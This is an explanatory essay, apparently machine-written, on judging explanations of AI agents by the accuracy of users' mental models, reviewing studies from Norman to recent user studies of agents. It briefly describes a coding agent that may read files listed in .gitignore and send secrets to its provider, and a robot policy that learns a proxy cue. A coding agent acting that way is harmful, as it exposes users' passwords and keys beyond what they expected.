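# Evaluating explanations of AI agents by the mental models users form

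## What a mental model of an AI agent is, and why explanations are judged by it

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions over many steps to reach a goal. People who use or oversee an agent form beliefs about how it works, and they use these beliefs to predict what it will do next. Psychologists call these beliefs a mental model. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, produce texts, pictures, videos and interactive tools meant to improve these models. One obvious way to judge an explanation is to check whether the people who receive it end up with a more accurate mental model.

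A wrong mental model can do damage. Programmers who use the version-control program Git keep a file called .gitignore, which lists files to leave out of a project's shared record, often including those that hold passwords and access keys. A programmer who uses a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, writes code and runs commands, may assume that the agent cannot read the listed files either. But the list is an instruction to Git, and an agent with ordinary access to the folder may still open a listed file and send its contents to the company that runs the AI. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) use this case as an illustration in the workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, but report no actual incident. They argue that agents make mental models harder to form and to study because agents are opaque, they adapt, and they act for their users across files, applications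 and the web.

### Agents, policies and language models

An agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. A training process usually produces this rule, rather than a person writing it. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, developers score the agent's behaviour with a number called the reward, and the training process adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

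In an invented example, a robot carries linen around a hospital. Its developers give it one point for each delivery and take away ten each time it skids on a wet floor. In training, every wet floor happens to be shiny and every dry one dull, and the robot learns a policy of turning back from shiny floors. This policy earns as much reward in training as one that detects water would.

A coding agent has a language model at its core, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, then trained further to follow instructions well. Software around the model runs the commands it writes and returns the results to it as text. The agent's policy is therefore a mapping from all the text so far to the next piece of text. Many current models also write a step-by-step passage, called reasoning text, before they answer or act. It reads like an explanation, but researchers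 have to test whether it reflects what produced the answer.

### Where the idea comes from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than events unfold to choose what to do. Craik required only that a model give the same outputs for the same inputs as the thing it represents. *Reasoning about possibilities*, a paper on the psychology of reasoning, recounts Craik's example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Philip Johnson-Laird, whose book *Mental Models* appeared in 1983, proposed a stricter theory, in which the structure of a mental model corresponds, as far as possible, to the structure of what it represents. The theory's website, *What are mental models?*, compares such a model to a stick figure, which keeps a person's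 overall shape but omits the fingers.

A second book called *Mental Models* came out in the same year. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie note that Johnson-Laird's treatment was general, while the chapters that Gentner and Stevens collected took up specific cases such as heat and electricity. Donald Norman's chapter, *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), dealt with everyday devices. Norman wrote that the purpose of a mental model is to let a person understand and anticipate a system's behaviour. The model need not be technically accurate, and usually is not, but it has to work well enough for the person who holds it.

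Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while they thought aloud. Although they were experienced users, they pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, even on machines that needed no clearing. Most had used several calculators and mixed up their features. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people have little ability to "run" them in their heads, and that the models lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices. The programmer's mistake about .gitignore is of this last kind, because it applies one tool's rule to a similar tool. That mistake is unsafe, whereas the calculator users' confusion only led to a few extra key presses.

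Norman also introduced a notation that is useful for evaluation. The system is t, a designer's or teacher's accurate description of it is the conceptual model C(t), and the user's mental model is M(t). A researcher's description of that mental model is C(M(t)). Nobody can inspect M(t) directly, so an evaluator who reports that users understand an agent has reconstructed C(M(t)) from their answers, drawings or predictions, and has compared it either with C(t) or with what the agent does. A poorly designed questionnaire distorts C(M(t)). For a large language model, C(t) is also incomplete, because even the developers lack a full account of how the model arrives at its outputs. Comparison with behaviour is therefore often the only firm comparison available.

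### Knowing how a system behaves and knowing how it works

Craik's tide predictor and Johnson-Laird's stick figure point to two kinds of knowledge that a person can have of a machine. A functional mental model is knowledge of what the system does in which circumstances, and a structural mental model is knowledge of its inner workings, though some authors reserve "functional" for knowing how to operate the system. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems and found that these two categories don't cover everything. Some studies instead capture analogies between the system and something familiar, or treat the system as a kind of person.

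A programmer who has seen a coding agent open ignored files a dozen times knows how it behaves and will predict the thirteenth case correctly. Another programmer may never have seen this happen but may know that the agent's request to open a file goes to the operating system, which does not consult .gitignore. That programmer can also predict the thirteenth case, and can work out what would happen with a different agent or a different kind of ignored file. *Mental models*, a set of UC Irvine course notes, says that functional models, which cover behaviour, are good for everyday use, while structural models, which cover inner workings, are good for breakdowns but hard to acquire from use alone. If so, explanations can contribute most by teaching inner workings, since users learn a fair amount about behaviour from experience. But knowledge of inner workings helps only people who can derive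 predictions from it, and Norman's observations give little reason for optimism that users can.

### The chain from explanation to performance

Few people want an accurate mental model for its own sake. The usual reason for caring about it is a causal chain that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, set out. First instructions give the user an initial mental model of the system, and explanations and experience then refine it. A good mental model in turn enables the user to perform well with the system, and to trust it and rely on it to the degree it deserves:

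explanation → mental model → performance, trust and reliance

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that explanations improve users' mental models and that better mental models improve performance, but either step can fail. They note that an explanation can overwhelm people with detail, discourage questions, or reinforce a flawed mental model. They also warn against assuming that a measure of performance is also a measure of the mental model, citing a 1984 study by Berry and Broadbent in which operators of a simulated industrial process could perform well while their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect.

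Some evidence does support the second arrow. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reviews work suggesting that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control override unsafe behaviour better than drivers who know only the controls. The paper's own experiment had the opposite result. In it, 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants each watched one of two videos about the same assistant. A four-minute video covered how to use it, while a nine-minute video also explained how a language model generates the suggestions and how the software filters them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a job application letter, while the software planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

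People who watched the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant worked, but their letters had more errors per word, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, and they accepted more of the faulty suggestions. Rismani and colleagues suspect that people who felt they understood the assistant trusted it too much and checked it less. The result needs some caution because the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, human raters found no difference in the overall quality of the letters, and a pilot with eight people had pointed in the opposite direction. The longer-video group also had fewer native English speakers (42% against 67%), although a follow-up analysis found no sign that this led the group to accept more faulty suggestions.

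Another reading is that people's mental models improved in a part the task did not use, which would do less to undermine the chain. The longer video taught them where suggestions come from, but its additional material did not cover how often suggestions are wrong, which they needed to know to catch the planted mistakes. On either reading, an evaluator who shows that an explanation improves understanding cannot assume that the rest of the chain follows.

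The mental model is worth measuring separately from performance because performance also depends on the agent's competence, the person's skill and the interface, and a good score covers only the situations tested. People carry their beliefs about the agent into new situations. An explanation also affects these beliefs more directly than it affects performance, so an error in them is easier to trace back to the explanation and repair.

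### Faithfulness, satisfaction and understanding

An evaluator can score an explanation on at least three properties, and the scores need not agree. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation reflects what actually produced the behaviour. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Understanding is the accuracy of the reader's resulting mental model. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) observe in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* that machine-learning researchers tend to evaluate explanations numerically, without people, while studies with human participants are more common in human-computer interaction. They list users' mental models, trust and task performance as separate things to measure.

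The scores can diverge widely, as in the example of the linen robot. Suppose the hospital's porters want to know why the robot sometimes turns back, and only corridors B and D have floors polished to a shine.

An engineer could give the porters a printout of the several million numbers that make up the policy. This explanation would be completely faithful, because those numbers produced the behaviour, but the porters would learn nothing from it.

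The manufacturer's leaflet might instead state that the robot avoids wet floors for everyone's safety. The porters would find this explanation clear and reassuring, but it is false. A porter who believed it would send the robot down corridor B on a dry day, and the linen would not arrive.

Finally, a colleague might pin up a note that reads "Turns back at B and D." The porters complain that the note gives no reason. It also isn't faithful, because the policy doesn't use corridor names. But anyone who reads it can predict what the robot will do on every round this month. The porters understand well how the robot behaves but not how it works, so their predictions will be wrong once somebody polishes corridor C.

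### Contradiction as the test of success

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) use the third property as a criterion for judging explanations. They consider an explanation successful if the reader's mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system's behaviour do not contradict that model.

Jacovi and colleagues use the running example of a self-driving car that hits a wall. The explanation is that debris covered the camera, so the software mistook a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign and drove at 50. A bump in the road then threw the car off course. A person who accepts this explanation forms expectations about cases that did not happen. With a clean lens, the software would have read the sign correctly. Without the bump, the car would still have been driving at 50 but would have stayed on the road.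 These expectations can be tested. If the car also misreads the sign with a clean lens, the person's mental model is wrong and has to change. Jacovi and colleagues regard explaining as a back-and-forth process in which such a contradiction is a normal step rather than a failure.

Under this criterion, faithfulness is useful because it helps produce a coherent mental model, but it is no longer necessary. Jacovi and colleagues point out that explanations between people rarely come with a guarantee of correctness, and that AI systems probably cannot give explanations that are both fully faithful and readable by people.

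The note about corridors B and D shows the drawback of this test. The note passes until somebody polishes another floor, so the verdict depends on how hard the evaluator looks for contradictions. Jacovi and colleagues accept this, and speak of a budget for the search whose size they leave to society or regulators. With a small budget, a mental model that is right about ordinary days will pass even if it is badly wrong about rare ones.

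Vagueness is a further problem, because a person who expects an agent to "do something sensible" will seldom see that expectation contradicted. Jacovi and colleagues intend a coherent mental model to support predictions, but an evaluator has to enforce that by making people commit to a prediction before they see what the system does. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a system's outputs, and much of the practical work on evaluating explanations consists of measuring it. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) singled out prediction tasks followed by interviews as a promising way to study mental models of AI.

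### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

All of these criteria require human readers, and most research on explainable AI has none. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had a title or abstract with terms that suggested an evaluation with people. Suh and colleagues read those, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included a human study of some kind.

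The figure is almost certainly too low, because a paper can report a user study without using the search's required words in its abstract. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. That would be about 3% of the 18,254, but this is only a rough estimate because the two groups collected their papers separately. An earlier survey, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences involved real users. The proportion depends heavily on which papers one counts. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error in their search would raise their figure only to 7%.

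Existing user studies are often weak. Most of those analyzed by Pičulin and colleagues lacked a baseline, or a placebo explanation to show whether any text would have had the same effect, and their participants and settings bore little resemblance to real ones. Suh and colleagues found 13 papers that did not report the number of participants, and many whose evaluation only asked participants whether the system seemed explainable, which measures satisfaction at best. Research on explaining agents often includes no user testing. In a small survey of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, cited by Suh and colleagues, 17 had none.

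## Deciding whose understanding matters and what they must be able to predict

A porter can plan this month's linen rounds from the note "Turns back at B and D". An engineer who has to stop the robot from turning back on dry floors learns little from it, because it leaves out the shine. Before choosing a test, an evaluator therefore has to name the reader, the decision that reader faces, and the behaviour the reader must foresee to decide well. Otherwise the test will probably include many questions that are easy to write but irrelevant to anyone's decisions.

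| Reader | Decision | What the reader must foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Person delegating a task | Whether to hand it over, and with what instructions and permissions | How far the agent will go, what it will touch, and when it will stop to ask |
| Teammate | Whether to accept a piece of the agent's work, check it or redo it | Which pieces are likely to be wrong |
| Developer debugging the agent | Which instructions, tools or training to change | How the agent will behave after the change |
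| Safety monitor | Whether to allow an action, block it or investigate | Whether the agent will do harm, even in rare situations or behind a harmless appearance |

The same programmer may fill the first three of these roles in one afternoon, and an explanation that works in one role can fail in the next. Most of the evidence so far concerns people who delegate to a system or work beside it, and it applies only partly to safety monitors.

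### Knowing when the system errs

A teammate mostly needs to know when the system is wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) defined this knowledge formally in *Beyond Accuracy*. For an input x, the system recommends an answer h(x). The system's error boundary is a function f(x, h(x)) that is true where the recommendation is correct and false otherwise. The person's mental model is a similar function, m(x′), that is true where the person trusts the system. The person's input is written x′ because the person and the system may have different information. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips medication, which the hospital's records omit, while the system may have newer test results.

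Where f and m disagree, the person either accepts a wrong recommendation or overrides a right one. The writing-assistant experiment by Rismani and colleagues suggests that knowing how the system reaches its answers doesn't necessarily prevent these mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues tested how people learn an error boundary with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes passed along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. The worker could accept the label or press a "compute" button for the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random and didn't expect workers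 to learn it. Workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed, for instance on every small circle.

Each condition had 25 workers, and on average they came closer to the best possible earnings as they played. Individual learning could be uneven, though. One worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned about those separately, and made another mistake on a red one. The worker began to distrust Marvin on all small circles, whatever their colour, only after that mistake.

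Workers earned more when a single combination of two features, such as "red and square", described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two such combinations to describe them. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features. The share of workers who chose the best action rose over time even when Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule for its errors, and never on others. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, the share stayed close to half.

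Bansal and colleagues take this last result to mean that workers found such a boundary hard to learn. The payoffs may partly explain the result. On objects outside the rule, accepting earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so even a worker who understood Marvin perfectly had little reason to accept. The results may also overstate how well people learn, because the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove those who weren't trying, and some of them may have tried and failed. Still, the comparison between simple and complicated boundaries supports the main conclusion that two equally accurate systems can produce different results when people use them.

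### What an update does to a good mental model

An update can turn a correct mental model into a wrong one. Bansal and colleagues report that, in a companion study from the same year, a more accurate version of a system could make the team perform worse if the new version failed on cases the old one had handled well. They measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

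Suppose an old version of a system is right on 80 cases out of 100 and a new one on 90, but the new one fails on 8 of the original 80. Its compatibility with the old version is 90%, because it is still right on 72 of those 80 cases. It makes half as many errors, but eight of its ten errors are on cases that users have learned not to check. An evaluation of users' understanding therefore applies to one version of a system, and the evaluator should repeat at least part of it after an update.

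Developers can try to teach people the error boundary, or they can change the system. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Bansal and colleagues recommend changing the system, sometimes giving up a little accuracy to make its errors easier to anticipate. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) reports that users held conflicting mental models of an information-seeking dialogue system, and that adapting the system's behaviour to those models made conversations more efficient and more successful. Anyone testing an explanation has to keep the system fixed, because the effect of changing the system could be mistaken for an effect of the explanation.

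### What a mental model of an agent contains

Marvin gave one label per object, whereas an agent's behaviour also depends on what has happened earlier in the task. In 2020 Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, studied a game in which one player gives one-word hints and the other guesses the target word. An AI agent called WordBot gave the hints. The researchers divided an accurate description of it into three components:

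- Global behaviour is how the agent acts over a whole session. WordBot did not remember earlier rounds and rarely adjusted its hints after a wrong guess.
- Knowledge distribution is what the agent knows well or badly. About 11% of its hints on food were bad, against 35% on geography.
- Local behaviour is how it produces a single output. WordBot gave synonyms 29% of the time and antonyms 11% of the time.

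They could not have worked this out from the design alone. WordBot had access to a database with plenty of facts about Paris, yet its hints for the word were "city", "usa" and "plant". Someone who knew about the database but had never seen the agent play would have expected better hints. Knowing how an agent works should help people with unfamiliar cases, but it can mislead them if they assume that the agent uses all the information it has.

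Gero and colleagues first had 11 people play while thinking aloud. The largest group of remarks, 18%, concerned moves that surprised the players. Some players made excuses for bad hints, while others blamed WordBot for hints that made sense once they saw the answer. In a second study, 89 people played online and then rated statements about WordBot. Players with lower win rates believed more strongly that it adjusted to their guesses (4.6 against 3.9 on average) and remembered past rounds (4.4 against 3.6). Both beliefs were false. People who played ten rounds did not have more accurate beliefs than those who played five.

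This is modest evidence that better mental models help people win. The researchers did not assign anyone a mental model, so winning may have shaped the beliefs instead. The three differences they found, with p-values of .01 and .02, would also probably not remain significant after a strict correction for the seven survey answers they compared. An evaluator can still use the three components as a checklist. For a coding agent, that means asking whether users know if the agent remembers yesterday's correction, which programming languages it handles badly, and what it does when a test fails.

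### Studies of current agents

Marvin and WordBot were small systems with narrow tasks. *HCAI Agentic Systems*, a paper on communication between people and agents, argues that today's agents are harder to describe because they attempt a wide and changing range of tasks, their output varies randomly and with the wording of the request, and they split work into many steps. Their error boundaries are probably more like the one Marvin's users failed to learn than the ones people did learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people.

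In *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, Brachman, Kunde and colleagues (2025) studied 24 employees of a large technology company who used an agentic chatbot to search for information. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a practitioner's summary of the study, 17 of them talked about search when describing the chatbot, and only 9 mentioned ideas such as language models. Many judged answers by simple signs such as length, and participants were highly confident in answers that were wrong. Sixteen wanted more detail about the system's logic, but only 11 of those opened the details provided. Users' requests are therefore a poor basis for deciding what to test, since these users asked about the system's logic but misjudged whether its answers were correct.

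People who delegate also need to predict how much an agent will do. The participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) had never used an agent and did not know what a prompt would set off. Some cautiously typed only the first step of a task, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. For other decisions, people need to predict where data goes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, found that people had simpler mental models of chatbots when these were connected to other companies' services rather than the maker's own, and trusted those chatbots more. Asking people about a chatbot's wrong answers would not show whether that trust was justified.

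*Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs et al., 2025) reports interviews with 13 Microsoft employees, eight of them in technical jobs, who built and used tools made of several cooperating agents. Many described such a tool as a team of experts, and one compared it to a building site with a plumber, an electrician and a carpenter. But they also complained of problems that fit these pictures badly: one agent's error fed into the next agent's work, agents got stuck in repetitive loops, and behaviour became harder to predict as the number of agents grew. A person who pictures a competent human team may well expect someone to notice that the team keeps repeating the same work. The interviews did not test whether anyone could predict these failures, but they suggest which ones a test for developers should include.

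### Measuring the error boundary of a translation system

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach of Bansal and colleagues to a system that produces free text. Each of 45 participants worked through 16 short passages. They heard French sentences, saw a machine translation into English, and chose which sentences to send to a "professional" for retranslation. A separate AI system then used the resulting text to answer a question about the passage, so participants' general knowledge could not affect the answer.

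Participants earned 12 points for a correct answer, minus a deduction proportional to the share of sentences they sent for retranslation. If they sent one sentence of four, they earned 9 points, and if they sent all four, they earned none. They lost 6 points for a wrong answer. To score well, they had to find the translation errors that mattered for the question and send only those sentences.

Participants who were fluent or intermediate in French improved with practice, while those with only basic French tended to send more and more sentences. Han and colleagues also compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation, giving each to 15 people. One explanation was a transcript of what the system had heard, and the other highlighted likely translation errors.

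| Explanation | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlighting produced the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people often requested retranslations of whatever it marked, and retranslations lowered the score. An evaluator who counted only correct answers would have picked the explanation with the worst overall result. Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts help people build better mental models and that highlights encourage over-reliance.

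The results support that conclusion only weakly. Each group had between four and seven people once participants were divided by language skill, and fluent speakers scored much better with no explanation (71) than with a transcript (54). The software that made the highlights also used a correct English version of the speech, which ordinary users would not have. Because the explanations stayed on screen throughout, the scores combine what people had learned about the system with what they could see on screen at that moment. Testing people on a few final passages without any explanation would have separated the two.

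### A specification for one coding agent

Suppose a small web company wants to evaluate a short guide to its coding agent. The guide's reader is a programmer who has used the agent for a month and does not know how it works inside. For each task, the programmer decides whether to let the agent run unattended or watch it and approve each step.

The programmer must be able to predict four behaviours that affect that decision. The first is whether the agent will open files that contain passwords or access keys, including the files listed in .gitignore that Sanchez and colleagues use as their example. The others are whether it will go beyond the task, whether it will delete or send data without asking, and whether it will report success while a test still fails. The specification leaves out the agent's coding style and exact sequence of actions because knowing them would not change the decision.

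The company can work out what counts as good enough from the costs of each mistake. For the first behaviour, assume that watching a task takes 15 minutes and always prevents an exposed key, that an exposed key takes eight hours to deal with, and that the agent would expose one in 5 tasks out of 100. Four programmers might then do as follows:

| Programmer | Exposures foreseen (of 5) | Safe tasks watched needlessly (of 95) | Correct predictions | Time lost |
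|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects exposure every time | 5 | 95 | 5% | 25 hours |
| Never expects exposure | 0 | 0 | 95% | 40 hours |
| Ana | 4 | 19 | 80% | about 14 hours |
| Ben | 2 | 19 | 78% | about 29 hours |

The programmer with the most correct predictions loses the most time. Ana and Ben are almost equally accurate, but Ben would lose less time if he watched every task. A sensible standard is that programmers who have read the guide lose, on average, less than 25 hours per 100 tasks and less than similar programmers who have not read it. The losses from wrong predictions about the other three behaviours need to be estimated separately.

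If an exposed key could ruin the company, watching every task is the better choice by the same calculation, however good the guide is. Denying the agent access to files that contain keys would then be cheaper and safer, and the evaluation could focus on behaviours that the company can't easily block.

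## Eliciting and scoring what users believe

The web company can ask its programmers to predict what the coding agent will do, but a wrong prediction doesn't show which belief caused it. *How to Answer Why* (Schrills and Franke, 2020) raises this problem for AI systems in general and describes three ways in which a person's mental model can differ from the system. The mental model can lack something relevant, include something irrelevant, or relate the right things to each other wrongly. For example, a programmer may wrongly expect the agent to leave a password file alone. She may not know that the agent opens files nobody has mentioned. She may think that .gitignore restricts it. Or she may know that it asks permission before deleting files and wrongly assume that it also asks before reading them. The guide would need a different correction in each case.

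To find out which correction it needs, the company has to elicit the programmers' beliefs, which means getting the programmers to express them in a form that others can examine. It then has to compare those beliefs with the facts about the agent. If it wants to choose between two versions of the guide, it also has to turn the comparison into a number.

### Ways to elicit a mental model

Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods for eliciting mental models into four families: researcher-led talk (such as interviews), participant-led talk (such as thinking aloud), structured judgements (such as comprehension questions), and things participants make or arrange (such as drawings and sorted cards). They warn that results are hard to compare across studies because each method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is. The review *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* suggests that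 researchers seldom choose among these assumptions deliberately. Their choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of mental models. The review also found that some studies evaluate one system, while others probe what people believe about a whole class of systems. It offers nine guidelines for choosing methods more deliberately and reporting them so that others can compare the results.

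An interviewer can follow up on vague answers and ask about the specific beliefs that affect a decision. This works only if people can put their beliefs into words and the questions don't suggest new ones. For example, a programmer who is asked whether the agent reads the files listed in .gitignore may start to suspect that it does, even if they had never thought about it before. According to *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), an updated version of the paper by Hoffman and colleagues, the method depends heavily on the interviewer's skill in designing questions. Block and Ragan also note in *Micro-entries* (2020) that people interviewed after a session may overgeneralise and forget important details.

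Thinking aloud doesn't rely on participants' memory, because they voice their thoughts while they work. Gero and colleagues used it to record the moments when WordBot's hints surprised its players. But Block and Ragan cite evidence that people stop talking when their mental load is high, so the recording may have gaps just when the agent does something confusing. Prompting participants to speak may interrupt the thinking the study is meant to capture.

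In a teach-back, the participant explains the system as if to somebody who doesn't know it. The explanation shows how the person's beliefs fit together, but its gaps are hard to interpret because people leave out both what they don't know and what they think is too obvious to mention. A written description after the task is easier to collect, and everyone can answer the same question. Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking for the system's main components or steps, and for circumstances in which people imagine it would make an error. Without the second question, people may describe only what the system does when it works correctly. Written answers also favour people who write fluently and at length.

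Card sorting requires less writing from participants, who group cards naming concepts, such as "reads a file", "runs a command" and "asks permission", by how similar they seem. The groups show which concepts a person associates, but not which ones they think lead to others. A diagram with arrows can show that, although people need time and some practice to draw a useful one. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which the quality of people's diagrams did not match how well they made predictions.

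Comprehension questions are quick to score and easy to compare, but they reveal only beliefs that the question writer anticipated. If a programmer imagines that a human at the AI company reviews the agent's work overnight, ticking boxes won't reveal this unless one of the boxes mentions it. People may also recognise a correct answer that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. It is therefore sensible to start with an open method, using a few people to discover what they believe, and then write closed questions to measure how common each belief is. Hoffman and colleagues consider a representative group of 10 to 12 participants enough for the open stage. When the same person answers both kinds of question, the open ones should come first.

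Elicitation can also change a mental model. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems, and having to explain one makes them notice the gaps. Block and Ragan propose using this effect by having participants repeatedly write short entries during use about the patterns they notice and how they explain them, so that researchers can see when a belief changes and what prompted the change. Every group in a comparison needs the same elicitation tasks, though. If only the programmers with the guide wrote entries, researchers couldn't tell whether the guide or the writing had improved their understanding.

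### From a description to a score

To score a user's description, an evaluator needs a list of facts to compare it with. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate this with an expert's short explanation of a car's cruise control, which says, for example, that a control unit calculates the car's speed from the rotation of the drive shaft. They break the explanation into ten concepts, seven relations between concepts and six complete propositions. The evaluator breaks a user's explanation into the same kinds of items and calculates the percentage of the expert's items that it contains. A user who states three of the six propositions scores 50% for propositions.

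This percentage ignores false statements. A driver who adds that the cruise control brakes for pedestrians would keep the same score, although that belief could kill somebody. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, use two terms from formal logic to separate accuracy from coverage. An explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. "The agent can open any file in the project folder" may be perfectly sound but is far from complete. A long guide that covers every feature and wrongly promises that the agent always asks before deleting a file is nearly complete but partly unsound.

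Users' beliefs can also be scored for completeness and soundness. Completeness is the percentage of an expert's propositions that a user reproduces, while the number of false statements indicates a lack of soundness. An evaluator who combines the two measures has to decide how many omissions are as bad as one falsehood. Evaluators often weight facts by importance. For a coding agent, the safest facts to include in the expert's list are those about its behaviour, which the evaluator can check by running the agent.

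Someone then reads each answer and marks which of the listed facts and errors it contains. Researchers call this coding, and because it takes judgement, two people usually code a sample of the answers independently to see whether they agree. Ideally, the coders don't know which explanation each participant received. Several of the studies below measure agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of codes that both coders applied divided by the number that at least one of them applied. Suppose the list has 18 codes, and one coder finds A, B and C in an answer while the other finds B, C and D. The index is 2/4, or 50%. Simple agreement would be 16/18, or 89%, because it also counts the 14 codes that neither coder applied. The Jaccard index is therefore the more demanding measure when most answers contain only a few codes. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the scoring is correct,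 because the list itself may contain a mistake.

Schrills and Franke propose a way to avoid coding. Participants would watch an invented AI diagnose patients, then reconstruct its rules from a menu, for example that a certain symptom makes a diagnosis of diabetes more likely when blood glucose is above a certain level. Because the researchers would have written the true rules, a computer could count the correct, missing and wrongly connected parts of each participant's version. The proposal had not yet been tried on participants, and a menu has the same weakness as comprehension questions because people can see the possible answers.

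### Teaching people how a music recommender works

Kulesza and his co-authors tried two kinds of scoring on systems that recommend music. In *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people used an internet radio program called AuPair for five days. Everyone received a 15-minute tutorial on how to use it, and half received another 15 minutes on how it chose songs, including how it judged whether two artists were similar from the words people used to describe their music.

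Participants then answered six multiple-choice questions about which of four actions would best bring a station closer to a stated goal. The researchers multiplied each answer's correctness (+1 or −1) by the participant's confidence, a number from 1 to 4 that reflected how many options the person could rule out, and added up the results:

score = Σ (correctness × confidence)

The total could range from −24 for someone who was certain of six wrong answers to +24 for someone who was certain of six right ones. This formula can give a higher score to the person with more wrong beliefs. Someone who is certain about everything and gets four questions right and two wrong scores 16 − 8 = 8, while someone who gets all six right with minimal confidence scores 6. Kulesza and colleagues found that their comparison came out nearly the same without the confidence weights.

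The group with the longer tutorial scored higher immediately afterwards (p = .004) and again on the fifth day (p < .001). Neither group's average changed significantly between the two tests, which suggests that people learned little of what the questions covered from several days of use. The participants whose scores improved most were also more likely to get the radio to play music they liked, though their success may have led to the improvement rather than resulted from it. The test also closely matched the tutorial, because the researchers chose the extra tutorial material by going through every action a user could take, and each question asked about one type of action. People evidently remembered what they were taught, but the scores don't show how well they would have understood anything else.

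The 2013 experiment varied how sound and complete the explanations were. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and received paper explanations of each choice. The recommender used 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as tempo and energy. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real trees. A less sound version showed one tree that imitated all 100, and the least sound showed one test on one feature. More complete explanations added the system's certainty, more of the similar listeners whose habits it had used, and an overview of the whole process.

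Kulesza and colleagues scored each person by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Two coders reached a Jaccard index of 83% on two transcripts before one of them coded the rest. Readers of the explanations that were high in both soundness and completeness got three of the top four scores, and nobody else described the song-selection process correctly. Most readers of the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium version to do best and the sound and complete explanations to overload people.

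Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, although very unsound explanations made people work harder and trust the explanations less. The study had only about four people per version, so this conclusion needs testing in further experiments. The scoring may also have favoured completeness, because coders could apply each code once per song. A person could therefore earn credit several times for the same correct idea, and a fuller explanation offers more correct ideas to repeat.

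Users' existing beliefs can also limit what they learn from an explanation. In 2007 Tullio and colleagues reported a six-week field study of a system that predicted whether managers were free to be interrupted. Electronic door tags displayed the prediction and a reason for it, such as "talking detected". According to *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the explanations helped people drop some misconceptions but didn't change the overall structure of their mental models. Kulesza and colleagues add that people often tried to fit contradictory evidence into the model they already had. An evaluator who elicits beliefs only at the end can't tell whether an explanation failed to teach something new or failed to correct an old belief. Eliciting beliefs before the explanation as well would show which. If early beliefs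 are this hard to change, an explanation may also help less after weeks of use than on the first day.

### Describing an agent that plays a game

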